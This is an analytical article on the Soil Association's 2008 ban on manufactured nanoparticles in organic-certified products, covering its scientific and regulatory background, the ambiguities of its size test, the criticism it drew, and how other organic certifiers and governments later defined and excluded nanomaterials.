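# The Soil Association's 2008 ban on manufactured nanoparticles: a private standard set before specific law

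## Nanoparticles, organic certification and the lack of specific rules before 2008

The Soil Association is a British charity that campaigns for organic food and farming. It also writes organic standards and owns a company that certifies businesses against them. In January 2008 it announced that products carrying its organic symbol could not contain manufactured nanoparticles, which are particles deliberately made at a size of roughly 100 nanometres or less. A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre. The ban applied to food and textiles, but its main target was cosmetics, because products containing such particles were already on sale.

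Neither British nor European law then had rules specific to nanoparticles in food or cosmetics. The Association blamed the government and said ministers had ignored scientific advice for three years. The complaint was partly fair. Judging it requires some knowledge of the particles, what an organic certifier can require, and what the government's advisers had recommended.

### What changes at the nanoscale

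The advice came from the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering, in their joint report *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). They defined the nanoscale as 100 nm down to about 0.2 nm, the size of an atom. A human hair is about 80,000 nm wide and a red blood cell about 7,000 nm.

Materials can behave differently at this scale for two reasons. The first is that smaller particles have more surface area for their mass. A sphere's surface-to-volume ratio is 6 divided by its diameter, so a gram of powder with grains 100 nm across has a hundred times the surface area of a gram of the same material with grains 10,000 nm across. Because reactions happen at surfaces, a substance that is inert as an ordinary powder may become reactive as a very fine one. The second is that quantum effects start to matter, especially towards the bottom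 of the range, and alter a material's optical, electrical and magnetic behaviour.

In *Nanotechnology*, a conference paper written for the Soil Association, Francis Blake (2008) traced the ban to a 2004 request from an organic cosmetics company to certify a sunscreen containing titanium dioxide nanoparticles. Titanium dioxide is a white mineral pigment, common in paint and food colouring, that sunscreen makers use because it blocks ultraviolet light. At ordinary particle size it leaves a white film on the skin. Particles much smaller than the wavelength of visible light (about 400 to 700 nm) scatter little of that light, so companies prefer nanoscale titanium dioxide, which goes on clear and still blocks ultraviolet.

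The academies found few studies of the dangers of manufactured nanoparticles, so they relied largely on evidence about polluted city air and workplace dusts. They concluded that at least some manufactured nanoparticles would be more toxic, weight for weight, than larger particles of the same chemical, and that nanoparticles would probably enter cells more easily. Some evidence suggested that titanium dioxide, used in sunscreens, does not get through skin, but it was unclear whether this held for people with sunburn or eczema. There was too little information to tell whether zinc oxide, another sunscreen ingredient, gets through. Almost all of the academies' concern was about free particles, such as those in a cream, because they thought particles embedded in a solid were unlikely to escape. They thought many nanotechnologies posed no new health risks.

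Origin matters as well as size, because a food certifier that banned every particle under 100 nm would also ban smoke. Volcanoes and wood fires produce nanoparticles, and some industrial processes produce them as an unintended by-product. Blake gives the example of homogenisation at very high pressure. Engineered nanoparticles are different in that a manufacturer makes them to obtain a new property.

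### Organic certification and the Association's two roles

On food, "organic" is a legal term. European Union law set the minimum requirements in 2008, and Britain kept them when it left the EU. The Soil Association's *What are organic standards?* describes the current procedure. Every business in the supply chain, including farms, packers and processors, must satisfy a certification body. The body inspects each business at least once a year and requires records covering the time between inspections. A business that passes gets a certificate and a schedule of the products it may sell as organic. The certification bodies are also checked every year, and they report to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra).

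A certifier can require more than the law does. The Soil Association's standards include the legal requirements and add stricter ones, and only businesses that meet them all, known as licensees, may print its symbol on their packaging. The extra rules are a private standard that binds only those who sign up. A food company that disliked one of them could move to another certifier and still lawfully sell its goods as organic, but it would lose the symbol, which had commercial value. The Association had about 4,500 licensees at the time of the ban, and its company now licenses over 70% of the organic food on sale in the UK.

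In 2008, organic law did not define "organic" for cosmetics such as face creams. The Soil Association lists health and beauty among the areas for which it wrote its own standards because EU law did not support them. Its certification company, Soil Association Certification, still handles cosmetics under a separate private accreditation, while Defra is the authority only for products within the scope of the organic regulation. General law against misleading descriptions applied to cosmetics, but no law required makers to be inspected or to meet a set organic content. The Soil Association's symbol meant most on cosmetics because the law required so little, but a cosmetics company could avoid the nanoparticle ban by giving up the symbol, and could still call its products organic without any certifier.

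The Association was thus both a campaigner and a government-approved inspector. The roles are formally separate, with the charity setting the standards and a wholly owned subsidiary handling certification. A new standard normally starts with research by staff, then goes to specialist committees and out to consultation with licensees and members (some 24,000 in 2008). A standards board decides, and a council elected by the members gives final approval. But the charity says openly that it has stricter rules "because we want to drive change."

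The Association acted as both certifier and campaigner on nanotechnology. It submitted evidence on nanotechnology policy to the government's science advisers in 2006, and it sat on the working group for a voluntary labelling scheme. Its press release of 15 January 2008, preserved in GMWatch's *Breaking news* (2008), announced a rule for licensees and demanded an immediate freeze on all commercial release of nanomaterials. The rule took effect because the Association had the power to make it, but the freeze was only a demand. Defra's approval of the Association as an inspector gave neither of them official weight.

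The Soil Association had acted ahead of the law before. Its standards excluded animal protein from livestock feed in 1983 and genetically modified (GM) crops in 1994. The feed rule came three years before British vets identified BSE, the cattle disease that spread through feed made from animal remains, and it gave the Association a strong example of having moved early. The GM rule has not been vindicated in the same way on health grounds. Still, supporters saw the nanoparticle ban as another early move. In *Organic Pioneer Says No to Nano* (2008), the campaigning organisation ETC Group praised the Association for doing again what it had done over GM about a decade earlier.

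### The 2004 report and the 2005 reply

The government had asked for the academies' study in June 2003. The working group was mostly scientists and engineers, but it also included the chair of the National Consumer Council and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt. It published its report, which made 21 recommendations, on 29 July 2004.

The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's most important recommendation for chemicals law was that regulators should treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new substance. Under the rules of the time, a company that already sold a chemical as an ordinary powder could start making it as a nanopowder without further tests. The two academies thought this was a mistake, because tests on the larger form are not a reliable guide to the smaller one.

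For consumer products, they wanted the relevant scientific committee to carry out a full safety assessment of any nanoparticle ingredient before it went on sale, and they wanted the ingredient included in the list of ingredients. They also wanted manufacturers to publish their safety-testing methods. To reduce the unknowns, they proposed a research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

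The academies also recommended that the release of manufactured nanoparticles into the environment be "avoided as far as possible" until more was known. The Association quoted those words in its press release but left out "into the environment", so that they read as advice about products in general. The academies were referring to factory waste and the clean-up of polluted groundwater. They were much less alarmed about sunscreen. Ultraviolet filters, unlike most cosmetic ingredients, already needed an assessment by the EU's scientific committee, and nanoscale titanium dioxide had received a favourable opinion. The Association disputed this, saying that the committee had not considered exposure to nano-sized particles. The academies saw no case for a general moratorium.

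That last conclusion, though, assumed "appropriate regulation and research along the lines just indicated". If that regulation and research never happened, the academies' report was a weaker argument against a freeze than it seemed.

The government replied in February 2005. It agreed that tests on a larger form of a substance could not establish the safety of its nanoparticles, that free nanoparticles should have a full safety assessment before use in consumer products, and that releases to the environment should be kept to a minimum for the time being. On labelling, it said only that consumers should be able to make informed choices. It promised an immediate research programme and an independent review after two years. It thought new rules for particular sectors would probably be needed, but that these would require agreement at European level.

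### What had followed by January 2008

The Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisory body, carried out the two-year review in *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007) and was most critical about research. The government had spent about £3 million over five years on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, an annual rate about a tenth of what the academies had proposed. It was putting £90 million over six years into helping companies bring nanotechnologies to market. Ministers had mostly left the safety work to academics competing for ordinary research grants, which routine toxicology seldom wins. The Council judged that understanding of toxicity was "little better than it was two years ago".

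The government had made more progress on environmental releases, the subject of the recommendation that the Association chose to quote. Ministers had introduced no regulation, but they had persuaded companies to hold off using nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land, and the Environment Agency knew of no such release in the UK.

The EU adopted its new chemicals regulation, REACH, in December 2006, and it came into force the following June. With a few exceptions, it classified nanomaterials as if they were the ordinary bulk substance, which the academies had advised against. It also required registration only for one tonne or more a year. The older rules had required notification of new substances from 10 kg, as *Regulating nanotechnologies* (2009), an article in the journal *Legal Studies*, points out. A tonne, a modest amount of an ordinary industrial chemical, may be a very large amount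 of a nanomaterial.

The government's main tool for learning what companies were making was Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, which opened in September 2006 for two years. It invited businesses and universities to send in what they knew about the properties of their engineered nanomaterials. Defra explained that year that there was very little evidence on the risks, which made it hard to tell how far existing controls reached or what others might be needed. The scheme was meant to supply that evidence. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quoted the minister, Lord Rooker, as saying, "It is critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved."

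DEFRA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme received few submissions. The first quarterly report recorded three submitters. By October 2007 there had been nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, according to Bergeson (2007), in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*. The next report, of 22 December, listed no new submissions, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell in *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, so the published total was still nine when the Soil Association announced its ban. The total was eleven by the seventh quarterly report, near the end of the scheme, according to CSEP Library (2009).

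Nobody had a reliable list of who was making what, so it is hard to say what share of the industry this was. Companies had told the government that they supported the scheme but worried that freedom of information requests would expose their trade secrets, and an official committee had found that the guidance needed improvement. Whatever the reason, regulators could not learn much from nine submissions in 15 months. The Council for Science and Technology had already advised Defra to consider compulsory reporting, as a last resort, if the voluntary scheme failed.

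Nanoparticles were still subject to general law. REACH covered nanomaterials as chemicals, the EU's Cosmetics Directive covered them in creams, and there were rules on food and food-contact materials. People in the organic movement sometimes wrote as if no law applied. Blake called the technology "totally unregulated", and the Swiss organic research institute FiBL said in its *Discussion paper on the use of nanotechnologies in organic production* (2008) that there were no national or international regulations, definitions or declaration requirements. This is roughly right only for rules written specifically for nanotechnology.

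Several official reviews had examined whether those general laws were enough. The review for the Food Standards Agency found no major gaps but left doubt about whether the rules would cover every use consistently. Defra's review found a number of gaps. A wider study for the Department of Trade and Industry, in December 2006, found many potential gaps and attributed most of them to missing knowledge. A law may depend on a weight threshold, or on whether a new ingredient is equivalent to a familiar one, and neither test works well if particle size changes the hazard and no one has measured how. The Council similarly thought the problem was mostly that existing law was difficult to apply, and saw less need for new law. *Regulating nanotechnologies* was more critical and described the existing provisions as ill-equipped for the purpose.

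Shoppers would have found it hard to see the difference between those two views. Most cosmetic ingredients needed no advance approval. In January 2008 a company could put nanoparticles of an unrestricted ingredient into a moisturiser and sell it on its own declaration that the product was safe, without disclosing the nanoparticles on the label.

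## The 2008 standard and how it was received

The Soil Association's rules already allowed titanium dioxide as a mineral, so the 2004 sunscreen application raised the question of whether particle size should matter. The standards board decided, as a precaution, that it should. According to Blake, the board decided to develop a ban, and staff then began researching what nanoparticles were and what a rule should say.

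The Association formed an expert group of scientists only after staff had concluded that the technology had no place in organic food. Blake says the group was meant to ensure that the decision rested on the best scientific advice, but by his own account it mostly helped to word a ban the Association had already decided on. At least one of the Association's scientific sources had also taken a side. Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist at the University of Ulster who gave it evidence, had written an appendix to ETC Group's 2003 paper calling for a global moratorium.

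The Association then consulted its licensees and members, and its council approved the standard in July 2007. Blake does not report how many people replied or whether any objected. The rule went into the 2008 edition of the standards, in a section headed "Genetic engineering and nanotechnology".

Blake gives several reasons for the ban. Nobody had tested the risks properly, and very small particles might get past the skin or the barrier that protects the brain. Companies were selling products faster than governments could regulate them, and were filing 80,000 nanotechnology patent applications a year. He also cites the reinsurer Swiss Re as saying the risks were probably too great to insure, though the passage he quotes is milder, warning of slow, chronic harm and comparing insurers' position with their experience of asbestos. His last reason is that organic farming relies on natural processes,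 and synthetic nanoparticles "would not exist in nature".

These reasons support different kinds of ban. Research could one day settle concerns about unknown effects, but no toxicity test could answer the objection that the particles are synthetic. Ball (2008) leaned towards the first reason in *Nanotechnology Presentation*, a talk given for the Association that February, saying the technology had no place in organic production until its effects were clear. A year later the Association leaned towards the second. Its memorandum to a parliamentary inquiry, printed in the House of Lords' *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), called synthetic nanoparticles incompatible with organic principles and also unnecessary. None of the three documents specifies what evidence would be enough to lift the ban.

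### The size test

The standard prohibits ingredients containing manufactured nanoparticles if the mean particle size is 200 nm or smaller and the minimum is 125 nm or smaller. It therefore bans a powder with a mean of 180 nm and a minimum of 110 nm but allows one with a mean of 250 nm and a minimum of 60 nm, even though some of the second powder's particles are well within the usual definition of a nanoparticle.

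Both limits are above the customary 100 nm, and Blake does not explain how the Association chose them. There was a scientific case for a higher limit. Friends of the Earth Australia told the House of Lords inquiry about laboratory work in which 200 nm particles of titanium dioxide picked up fragments of bacteria and carried them into human intestinal tissue. But this supports a higher limit on individual particles, whereas a product can pass the Association's test with any number of small particles if it contains enough large ones to raise the mean.

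The standard doesn't say how to calculate the mean particle size, so it is unclear how many large particles would exempt a powder from the ban. For example, a powder might contain 900 particles of 50 nm and 100 of 500 nm. If each particle counts equally, the mean is (900 × 50 + 100 × 500) ÷ 1,000, or 95 nm, and the powder is banned. But mass rises with the cube of diameter, so the 100 large particles make up about 99% of the material. If particles are weighted by mass, the mean is about 496 nm and the powder is allowed.

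A manufacturer could exploit this by adding larger particles to a powder of only 50 nm particles. Lifting a simple average above 200 nm would take more than one 500 nm particle for every two small ones. If the average were weighted by mass, slightly more than one for every 2,000 would be enough. There is no sign that anyone tried this, but a certifier would have needed to decide how to calculate the average before testing a borderline product.

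The press release of 15 January 2008, as GMWatch reproduced it, made the test less clear. It applied the 125 nm limit to the "basic" particle size, where the standard uses "minimum". The difference could matter because fine powders clump. If "basic" refers to the separate grains, a sunscreen made from 20 nm grains meets the ban's 125 nm criterion however large the clumps are. If a clump counts as one particle, the same sunscreen might be allowed.

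The release also said that the ban covered textiles, which seems to have been more than the standards contained. Ball told his audience that the wording appeared in three places in the standards, covering farming, food processing, and health and beauty, and he did not mention a textile section. The farming rule would presumably have applied to growing organic cotton, but nothing in the sections Ball listed would have stopped a licensed clothing company from adding a nanosilver finish to the cloth.

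The rule did not cover natural nanoparticles, such as those in wood smoke. For the time being, it also left out incidental ones, which Blake said the Association would research in early 2008 and report on that June. In March 2009 the Association still did not know which processes produced them or in what quantities. In its memorandum, it gave milk homogenisation as an example and explained that it had not acted because the processes were well established and few organic consumers or licensees were aware of the issue. These reasons are practical and do not show that the particles in homogenised milk are any safer than manufactured ones.

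### Whether it was the first

The Soil Association said in its press release, "We are the first organisation in the world to take action." The trade press repeated the claim, including Cosmetics Business in *Soil Association bans nanoparticles* (2008). Blake makes the same claim without qualification in the paper's abstract but later adds "to our knowledge". Ball said only that the Association believed its standards were the first.

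Australia had a standard excluding nanotechnology at least as early as the Soil Association did. Paull (2011), in *Food, Agriculture and Nanotechnology*, quotes the Australian national standard for organic and biodynamic produce, dated 1 July 2007. It excluded products made using nanotechnology, as well as products that had been treated using it or had ingredients treated that way. The Soil Association's council approved its own rule sometime that month, and the Association announced it as taking effect six months later. Paull had no motive to belittle the Association, since he wanted the whole organic sector to adopt such bans.

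The Association may still have been the first to ban nanoparticles by measured size, because the Australian passages that Paull quotes contain no size limit. But in 2009 it repeated the broad claim to the Lords and said that Australia had followed its lead, citing the Biological Farmers of Australia, the country's largest organic body. That organisation may well have acted later than the Association, but the ban in Australia's national standard came before the British one.

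### Supporters and the "nano-free" symbol

ETC Group gave the standard its warmest welcome, calling the Association's mark "effectively the world's first nano-free symbol". The group was an ally of the Association, whose press release listed Jim Thomas of ETC Group as a contact for journalists and whose memorandum to the Lords put ETC Group first among the sources of its concerns. ETC Group's *Too small to be beautiful?* predicted that organic food could become a "safe haven" for people who did not want to gamble on nanotechnology, as it had with GM.

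Technology Law Source's *New Soil Association standard bans engineered nanoscale materials* (2008) described the logo as a "reverse" label. Companies did not have to disclose nanoparticles, so shoppers could not look for a warning, but they could now look for a logo that promised a product had none. For a shopper worried about sunscreen, this was probably the best information available. "Nano-free" was still an overstatement, because the rule allowed incidental nanoparticles and some powders with a substantial nanoscale fraction.

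The wider public seems to have paid little attention. Robert Falkner called the announcement "little-noticed" in Chatham House's *Nanotechnology Dangers* (June 2008). He also wrote that foods and cosmetics with nanotechnology additives could no longer be labelled organic, but this applied only to products carrying the Association's symbol.

### Natural and man-made particles

Ball said that British scientists, whom he did not name, had "roundly criticised" the Association. He replied that the Association was not against science and welcomed nanotechnology in medicine, but wanted proper evaluation first.

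The longest-lasting criticism was of the exemption for natural particles. The Soil Association had justified it in the press release by saying that "life has evolved with these". The science writer Brian Clegg (2010) attacked the distinction two years later and returned to it in 2014. In *Soil Association versus science*, he argues that if particles are dangerous because of their size, their origin makes no difference. Soot and viruses, for example, are both natural and harmful.

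Clegg had put this to the Association and received several answers. One was a comparison with carbon dioxide, which is not a problem where it occurs naturally in the air but is when humans add more. He replied that too much carbon dioxide is harmful wherever it comes from. Another was that the Association could not control natural nanoparticles in the environment. He pointed out that it could control what went into a certified product, and that the rule did not stop manufacturers from adding natural nanoparticles on purpose. *Nano Nightmares*, a University of Bristol blog post that appears to describe the same exchange, adds that life also evolved with salmonella and cliffs.

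Clegg is right that evolution does not make a particle safe. The Association partly conceded this in its press release, which acknowledged health concerns about some long-established nanoparticles, such as those in polluted air. Howard made a more defensible argument to the Lords, that people are "quite likely" to be adapted to things they have met throughout their evolutionary history, so new materials deserve more suspicion. This is a reason to test manufactured particles first, but it only weakly supports exempting natural ones altogether.

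Clegg's remedy, a ban on all nanoparticles, could have ruled out organic milk if it judged particles by size regardless of origin. The Food Standards Agency told the inquiry that milk naturally contains micelles, tiny clusters of molecules, between 50 and 500 nm across.

Lord Krebs, who chaired the inquiry, suggested a different dividing line. Toxicologists had told his committee that they worried about particles, natural or manufactured, that persist in the body or react with it at the nanoscale. Howard agreed that long-lived metallic particles needed great care. But he said that a particle lasting only half an hour or an hour might also do harm if people ate enough of it, and pointed out that drug companies were already using tiny capsules to get medicines into the brain. Georgia Miller of Friends of the Earth Australia objected that nobody yet knew enough about which particles persisted.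 Krebs's criterion is closer to the hazard, but in 2008 a certifier would have found it much harder to apply than a test of whether someone had made the particles deliberately.

The Association also told Clegg that the organic movement nearly always takes a "principles-based regulatory approach" in preference to judging each case on scientific information. He took this as an admission that the ban was a knee-jerk reaction. In its memorandum to the Lords, the Association argued more fully that regulators would never get complete safety data for every product, so decisions would depend on personal judgement and be open to lobbying. It wanted a general review of whether science was ready for case-by-case approval. That is a reasonable proposal, but the Association also called the review's negative outcome "inevitable", which leaves little reason to hold one.

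### The comparison with GM

The Association compared nanotechnology with genetic modification throughout. In its press release, it said that in both cases companies had moved ahead of the science, and that officials demanded strong proof of harm while accepting weak reassurances. It said nanotechnology was worse because it had no official assessment process and no labelling. Blake thought the issue was "potentially bigger than GM".

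Much of this was fair as a complaint about how governments handle new technology. The point about assessment was too sweeping, because ultraviolet filters did go to a European scientific committee. The comparison with genetically modified crops also does not address whether the physical risks are alike. Unlike grains of titanium dioxide, those crops can reproduce and cross with neighbouring plants.

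Sue Davies of the consumer group Which? warned the Lords to be careful with the parallel between nanotechnology and GM because the two were "so very different". She said the lesson from GM was that its developers had failed to foresee how supermarkets and shoppers would react. Which? wanted compulsory approval before sale and did not support a moratorium, partly because it could not see how anyone would define or enforce one.

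Nanotechnology is also a much broader category than GM. The Food Standards Agency thought it could be misleading to treat it as a single discipline, since the word covered everything from fat droplets in mayonnaise to carbon tubes in tennis racquets. Howard made a similar point in the Association's press release, saying that many applications, such as self-cleaning glass, were not threatening at all. This is a weak objection to the standard, which dealt only with particles in ingredients, but a stronger one to the freeze the Association demanded on all commercial release of nanomaterials.

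### The trade response and the Chinese factory study

The cosmetics industry replied that nobody had shown a special risk. Cosmetics & Toiletries' *UK Soil Association Bans Nanoparticles* quoted John Bailey of the Personal Care Products Council, the American trade association. He cited a US Food and Drug Administration taskforce, which had concluded that the science did not show products with nanotechnology to be a greater safety concern and that they needed no special label. The Soil Association had complained about this kind of argument, which treats a lack of evidence as a point in the product's favour. Bailey's point was accurate, but it was not very reassuring because so little toxicology had been done by 2008.

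The magazine also asked whether finished cosmetics contained nanoparticles at all, since the particles clump together in many formulas. Friends of the Earth Australia partly answered this question in its evidence to the Lords, saying that a clump can keep nearly the same surface area as the particles that form it, and that nobody knew how far clumps broke up again inside the body.

In the summer of 2009 the Association found what looked like proof of harm. A paper in the *European Respiratory Journal* described seven women who fell ill at a Chinese printing factory, two of whom died. SciDev.Net's report, *Nanoparticles killed women study claims*, said that the paper claimed to be the first to document human disease caused by nanoparticles. The Association cited the case that September in a letter to the *Guardian*, and Technology Law Source quoted the letter at length. The Association wrote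 that researchers had found nanoparticles in the paint and deep in the women's lungs, and it repeated its demand for a freeze in the words of its 2008 press release.

Technology Law Source called the letter "a good example of bad science put to a questionable use" because it ignored severe criticism of the study. One critic told SciDev.Net that the factory was a "total failure in health and safety procedures". Palmer and Felwick, in *Regulators struggle with nanotechnology*, treated the case as an industrial accident. The women had breathed fumes from heated polystyrene boards as well as particles, so finding particles in their lungs did not establish what had injured them.

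Not every specialist dismissed the study. Andrew Maynard, chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, told the *Daily Telegraph* that people should take it "very seriously" (report copied in GMWatch, *Two dead in China from nanoparticles*, 2009). The case justified more research and better protection for workers, but it was poor evidence about sunscreens and face creams, which people put on their skin and do not inhale as hot fumes for months.

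### What came off the shelves

As far as the record shows, the ban changed very little for products the Association already certified. *UK Organic Certifier Bans Nanotech Products From Bearing Label*, in the trade newsletter The Rose Sheet, reported that the ban took immediate effect and covered products already carrying the symbol. At the time the Association said it certified 2,600 health and beauty products from 80 manufacturers, but neither its press release nor Blake's paper names a product that had to change its recipe or give up the symbol. The press release named brands including L'Oréal, Lancôme and Boots Soltan as examples of companies using the technology, and did not describe any of them as a licensee.

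Blake expected the standard to have minimal consequences for licensees, "with the possible exception of sunscreens", and described it as preventative. There was almost nothing to remove from food, since even in 2009 the Food Standards Agency knew of only two kinds of nanotechnology food product on sale in Britain. Both were supplements, one containing colloidal silver and the other a nanoscale form of co-enzyme Q10.

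Sunscreen was the one product for which the ban had an obvious drawback. The Association told the Lords that there was no significant general need for nanoscale materials in health and beauty products, but people may be more willing to wear a sunscreen that goes on clear. The Bristol post weighs the benefit of preventing skin cancer against a risk not linked to any known death. According to the post, current evidence shows that the particles stay on the surface of the skin. An organic company could still make a mineral sunscreen with larger particles, but it would leave a white film. Blake does not say whether the company that applied in 2004 did so.

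## What other certifiers and governments did after 2008

Blake ended his 2008 paper by offering to share the Soil Association's work and calling on all private standards organisations to adopt its rule. Over the next three years several organic bodies excluded nanotechnology, but the larger ones did not use the Association's size test. Governments mostly chose labelling and safety assessment, and the EU did not write an exclusion into its organic law until 2018.

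### Spread through organic standards

Smaller certifiers were among the first to follow. *US organic standards board to ban nanotechnology from organic food* (2009), a trade article in The Organic & Non-GMO Report, reported that Austria Bio Garantie had banned nanoparticles in cosmetics and that the US-based Organic Crop Improvement Association had added a clause on nanotechnology to its standard.

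By 2010, Demeter-International, which sets standards for biodynamic farming (an older relative of organic farming), had excluded nanotechnology from all Demeter-certified products. Its clause, which Paull quotes, cites the precautionary principle. Demeter promised to review the policy as new information appeared and to monitor what other organic certifiers were doing.

Canada amended its national organic standard in 2010 to exclude nanotechnology. *Canada bans nanotechnology in organics*, in The Organic & Non-GMO Report, reported that one company was already selling a nano-pesticide it called organic, and that some personal care products promoted as organic contained nanoparticles.

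IFOAM, the international federation of organic movements, approved a position on manufactured nanomaterials in April 2011. The trade site organic-market.info described it as a synthesis of positions that many members had already taken. IFOAM wants companies to stop using these materials in commercial products until there is evidence that they are safe, and asks producers, handlers and certifiers to refuse them until then. IFOAM thus gives a condition for lifting the ban, which the Soil Association had not done, but it does not explain what evidence would be enough.

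Most of this shows only the order of events, and the later bans may not have been copied from earlier ones. The best evidence of British influence comes from Paull, who named the Australian, Soil Association and Demeter exclusions as models for a rule covering the whole organic sector at an organic trade fair in Nuremberg in February 2011. IFOAM, which had organised the session, lists his paper as related reading beside its own position. A presentation by FiBL (2011) also begins its timeline of the "nano-organic debate" with the Soil Association's draft standard of 2007. IFOAM's members could therefore easily have known about the British rule.

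The Soil Association seems to have helped put nanotechnology on the organic movement's agenda without much affecting how other bodies worded their rules. Their definitions came from elsewhere. IFOAM's *The Use of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials in Organic Agriculture* (2011) calls the usual 100 nm limit "somewhat arbitrary" and notes that several organisations had proposed 300 nm for food, a figure that came from Friends of the Earth. Paull and Lyons (2008), in *Nanotechnology: The Next Challenge for Organics*, attributed it to the group's report on nanotechnology in food, and American campaigners cited the group for it the following year.

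### The American recommendation and the 2015 memo

In the United States, this was a matter of public law from the start because the Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs the national organic standard. The National Organic Standards Board, an advisory body, recommends changes to the standard. In September 2009, the Board's materials committee voted 4–1 for a complete ban on nanotechnology, except for uses required by law. The proposal, *Nanotechnology in Organic Production, Processing, and Packaging* (2009), defined nanotechnology as working at roughly 1 to 100 nm.

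In an opinion attached to the proposal, a minority objected that a total ban would mark the technology as permanently incompatible with organic methods, so allowing a safe and useful nanomaterial later would look like weakening the standard. They preferred to classify engineered nanomaterials as synthetic. American organic law prohibits synthetic substances unless they appear on the National List, so a manufacturer could then petition to add one material at a time.

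Campaigners also wanted the synthetic classification, but together with a ban. Hansen (2009), in *Comments of Consumers Union on Agricultural Marketing Service, Notice of the Meeting*, argued that the approval of an ordinary substance should not extend to its nanoscale form. Organic growers may use copper as a fungicide, for example, and without such a rule a company might sell them nanoscale copper under the same approval. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had found the same gap in British chemicals law in 2004.

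The Board then obtained a technical review, USDA's *Nanotechnology in Organic Production, Processing and Packaging* (2010), which considered size alone a poor test. Its evidence included an experiment on a freshwater alga. Titanium dioxide produced half its maximum effect on the alga at 35.9 milligrams per litre of water in its ordinary form and at 5.83 in its nanoscale form, making the nanoscale form about six times as toxic. The difference was about sixteenfold for copper oxide but almost zero for zinc oxide, apparently because zinc oxide dissolves and the dissolved zinc does the damage. The review called for case-by-case analysis and cited researchers who thought that particles above about 30 nm did not generally need more scrutiny than the bulk material.

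In October 2010 the National Organic Standards Board voted 14–0 for a revised recommendation, *Engineered Nanomaterials in Organic Production, Processing and Packaging* (2010). The recommendation adopted the minority's idea of treating engineered nanomaterials as synthetic, but asked for an immediate prohibition while the Board studied the subject further. It also raised the upper size limit to about 300 nm, a figure the Board credited to consumer and environmental groups, although the 30 nm research in the Board's own review pointed towards a lower limit. Like the 2009 proposal, the new definition covered only materials made for properties that exist at the nanoscale, and excluded particles produced incidentally by milling or homogenisation. Neither document mentions the Soil Association.

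Agriculture XPRT's *U.S. National Organic Program Approves Ban on Engineered Nanomaterials from Organic Products* reported that the USDA programme accepted the recommendation on 17 December 2010. But the programme said that, without an agreed legal definition, certifiers would find it hard to identify nanomaterials or verify their absence. Nearly four years later, Coleman (2014), in *Nanomaterials in Organic Food?*, complained on behalf of a farm policy group that the programme had done nothing to implement the recommendation.

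USDA responded in March 2015 with a two-page policy memorandum by Miles McEvoy, who ran its organic programme. Under this policy, nobody may use an engineered nanomaterial in organic production unless USDA has added it to the National List. Each material is reviewed separately: a company must petition for it, the Board must review and recommend it, and USDA must consult the public before listing it. McEvoy wrote that the programme does not consider nanotechnology "intrinsically benign or harmful", whereas the Soil Association considers it incompatible with organic principles. He also declined to adopt the Board's 300 nm definition and referred readers to descriptions by other federal agencies.

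The American system has much the same immediate effect on a food company as a ban, but it includes a procedure for changing the decision, which the 2008 standard did not.

### Comparing the definitions

In *Growing Together* (*Journal of Environmental Law*, 2017), Karinne Ludlow compared the organic standards that exclude nanotechnology. The Australian standard had no size limit in the passages Paull quoted from 2007, but it had one by 2017.

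| Standard | Size range | Must size give the material new properties? | Powder with every grain 110 nm across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil Association | Mean of 200 nm or less and minimum of 125 nm or less | No | Prohibited |
| Australia | About 1–300 nm | No | Prohibited |
| IFOAM | About 1–300 nm | Yes | Prohibited if it has such properties |
| Canada | 1–100 nm | Yes | Outside the range |

The 110 nm powder fails the British test because its mean and minimum particle sizes are both 110 nm. In Canada the same powder is too coarse to count as nanotechnology, although other organic rules might still exclude it.

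The Canadian rule is sometimes the stricter one. The powder mentioned earlier, with a mean particle size of 250 nm and a minimum of 60 nm, passes the Soil Association's test, but its smallest grains are within Canada's range. A company selling to organic manufacturers in both countries could therefore find each of these powders acceptable in one country and doubtful in the other.

The standards also differ on packaging and machinery. IFOAM prohibits nanomaterials in packaging and on surfaces that touch the product. Canada created a limited exception in 2015 for processing equipment, work surfaces and packaging, because the use of nanomaterials in them was growing.

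### Ludlow's criticism

Ludlow, a legal scholar at Monash University in Australia, was mainly interested in how organic rules affect everyone else. Governments often try to let farmers who adopt a new technology work alongside those who reject it. She argues that this is difficult if those who reject it do not say clearly what they object to.

She first objects to the reasons given in the standards. Australia's excludes nanotechnology as incompatible with organic principles. IFOAM's relies on precaution and on rejecting "unpredictable" technologies, but does not explain how to judge predictability. Canada's states that it makes no claim that organic products are healthier or safer. A shopper who sees "organic" on a packet cannot tell which of these messages the certifier intended, and developers do not know what evidence might change the certifier's mind. This criticism fits the Soil Association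 well, since its reasons for the ban shifted, as described earlier.

She then notes that international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization were converging on a definition of 1 to 100 nm, while organic standards were using several different ranges. She adds that some definitions are open-ended, so companies cannot predict whether the next technique will fall inside them. This second point applies less to the Soil Association, whose numerical limits are unusually definite, although it never said how to calculate the mean.

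None of the standards Ludlow examined deals with nanoparticles that get into a product by accident. All of them ban the deliberate use of GM crops, and most also address accidental GM traces, though in conflicting ways. EU law allows up to 0.9% of approved GM material in organic food if it is accidental and unavoidable, while Australia allows none. No standard explains why it leaves out accidental nanoparticles, and Ludlow thinks the omission arguably shows how arbitrary the rules are.

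In Western Australia, GM canola blew from a neighbour's land onto an organic farm, and the certifier withdrew the farm's certification. The owners sued the neighbour and lost, and the trial judge found that the certifier had misunderstood its own rules. A food processor whose water supply picked up nanoparticles from a filter could be in a similar position. The American board considered this example in 2010. It said that a business should not have to move or give up organic production because of contamination it could not control or avoid, but this was part of a recommendation, not a rule in force.

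Ludlow worries more broadly that governments which try to accommodate every private standard will end up following the strictest one, defeating their own policy of allowing a technology. The evidence for this is much stronger for GM crops than for nanotechnology. Pollen spreads between farms, so one farmer's organic status can restrict what a neighbour plants, whereas a rule about what a licensee may put in a face cream doesn't restrict other companies in this way.

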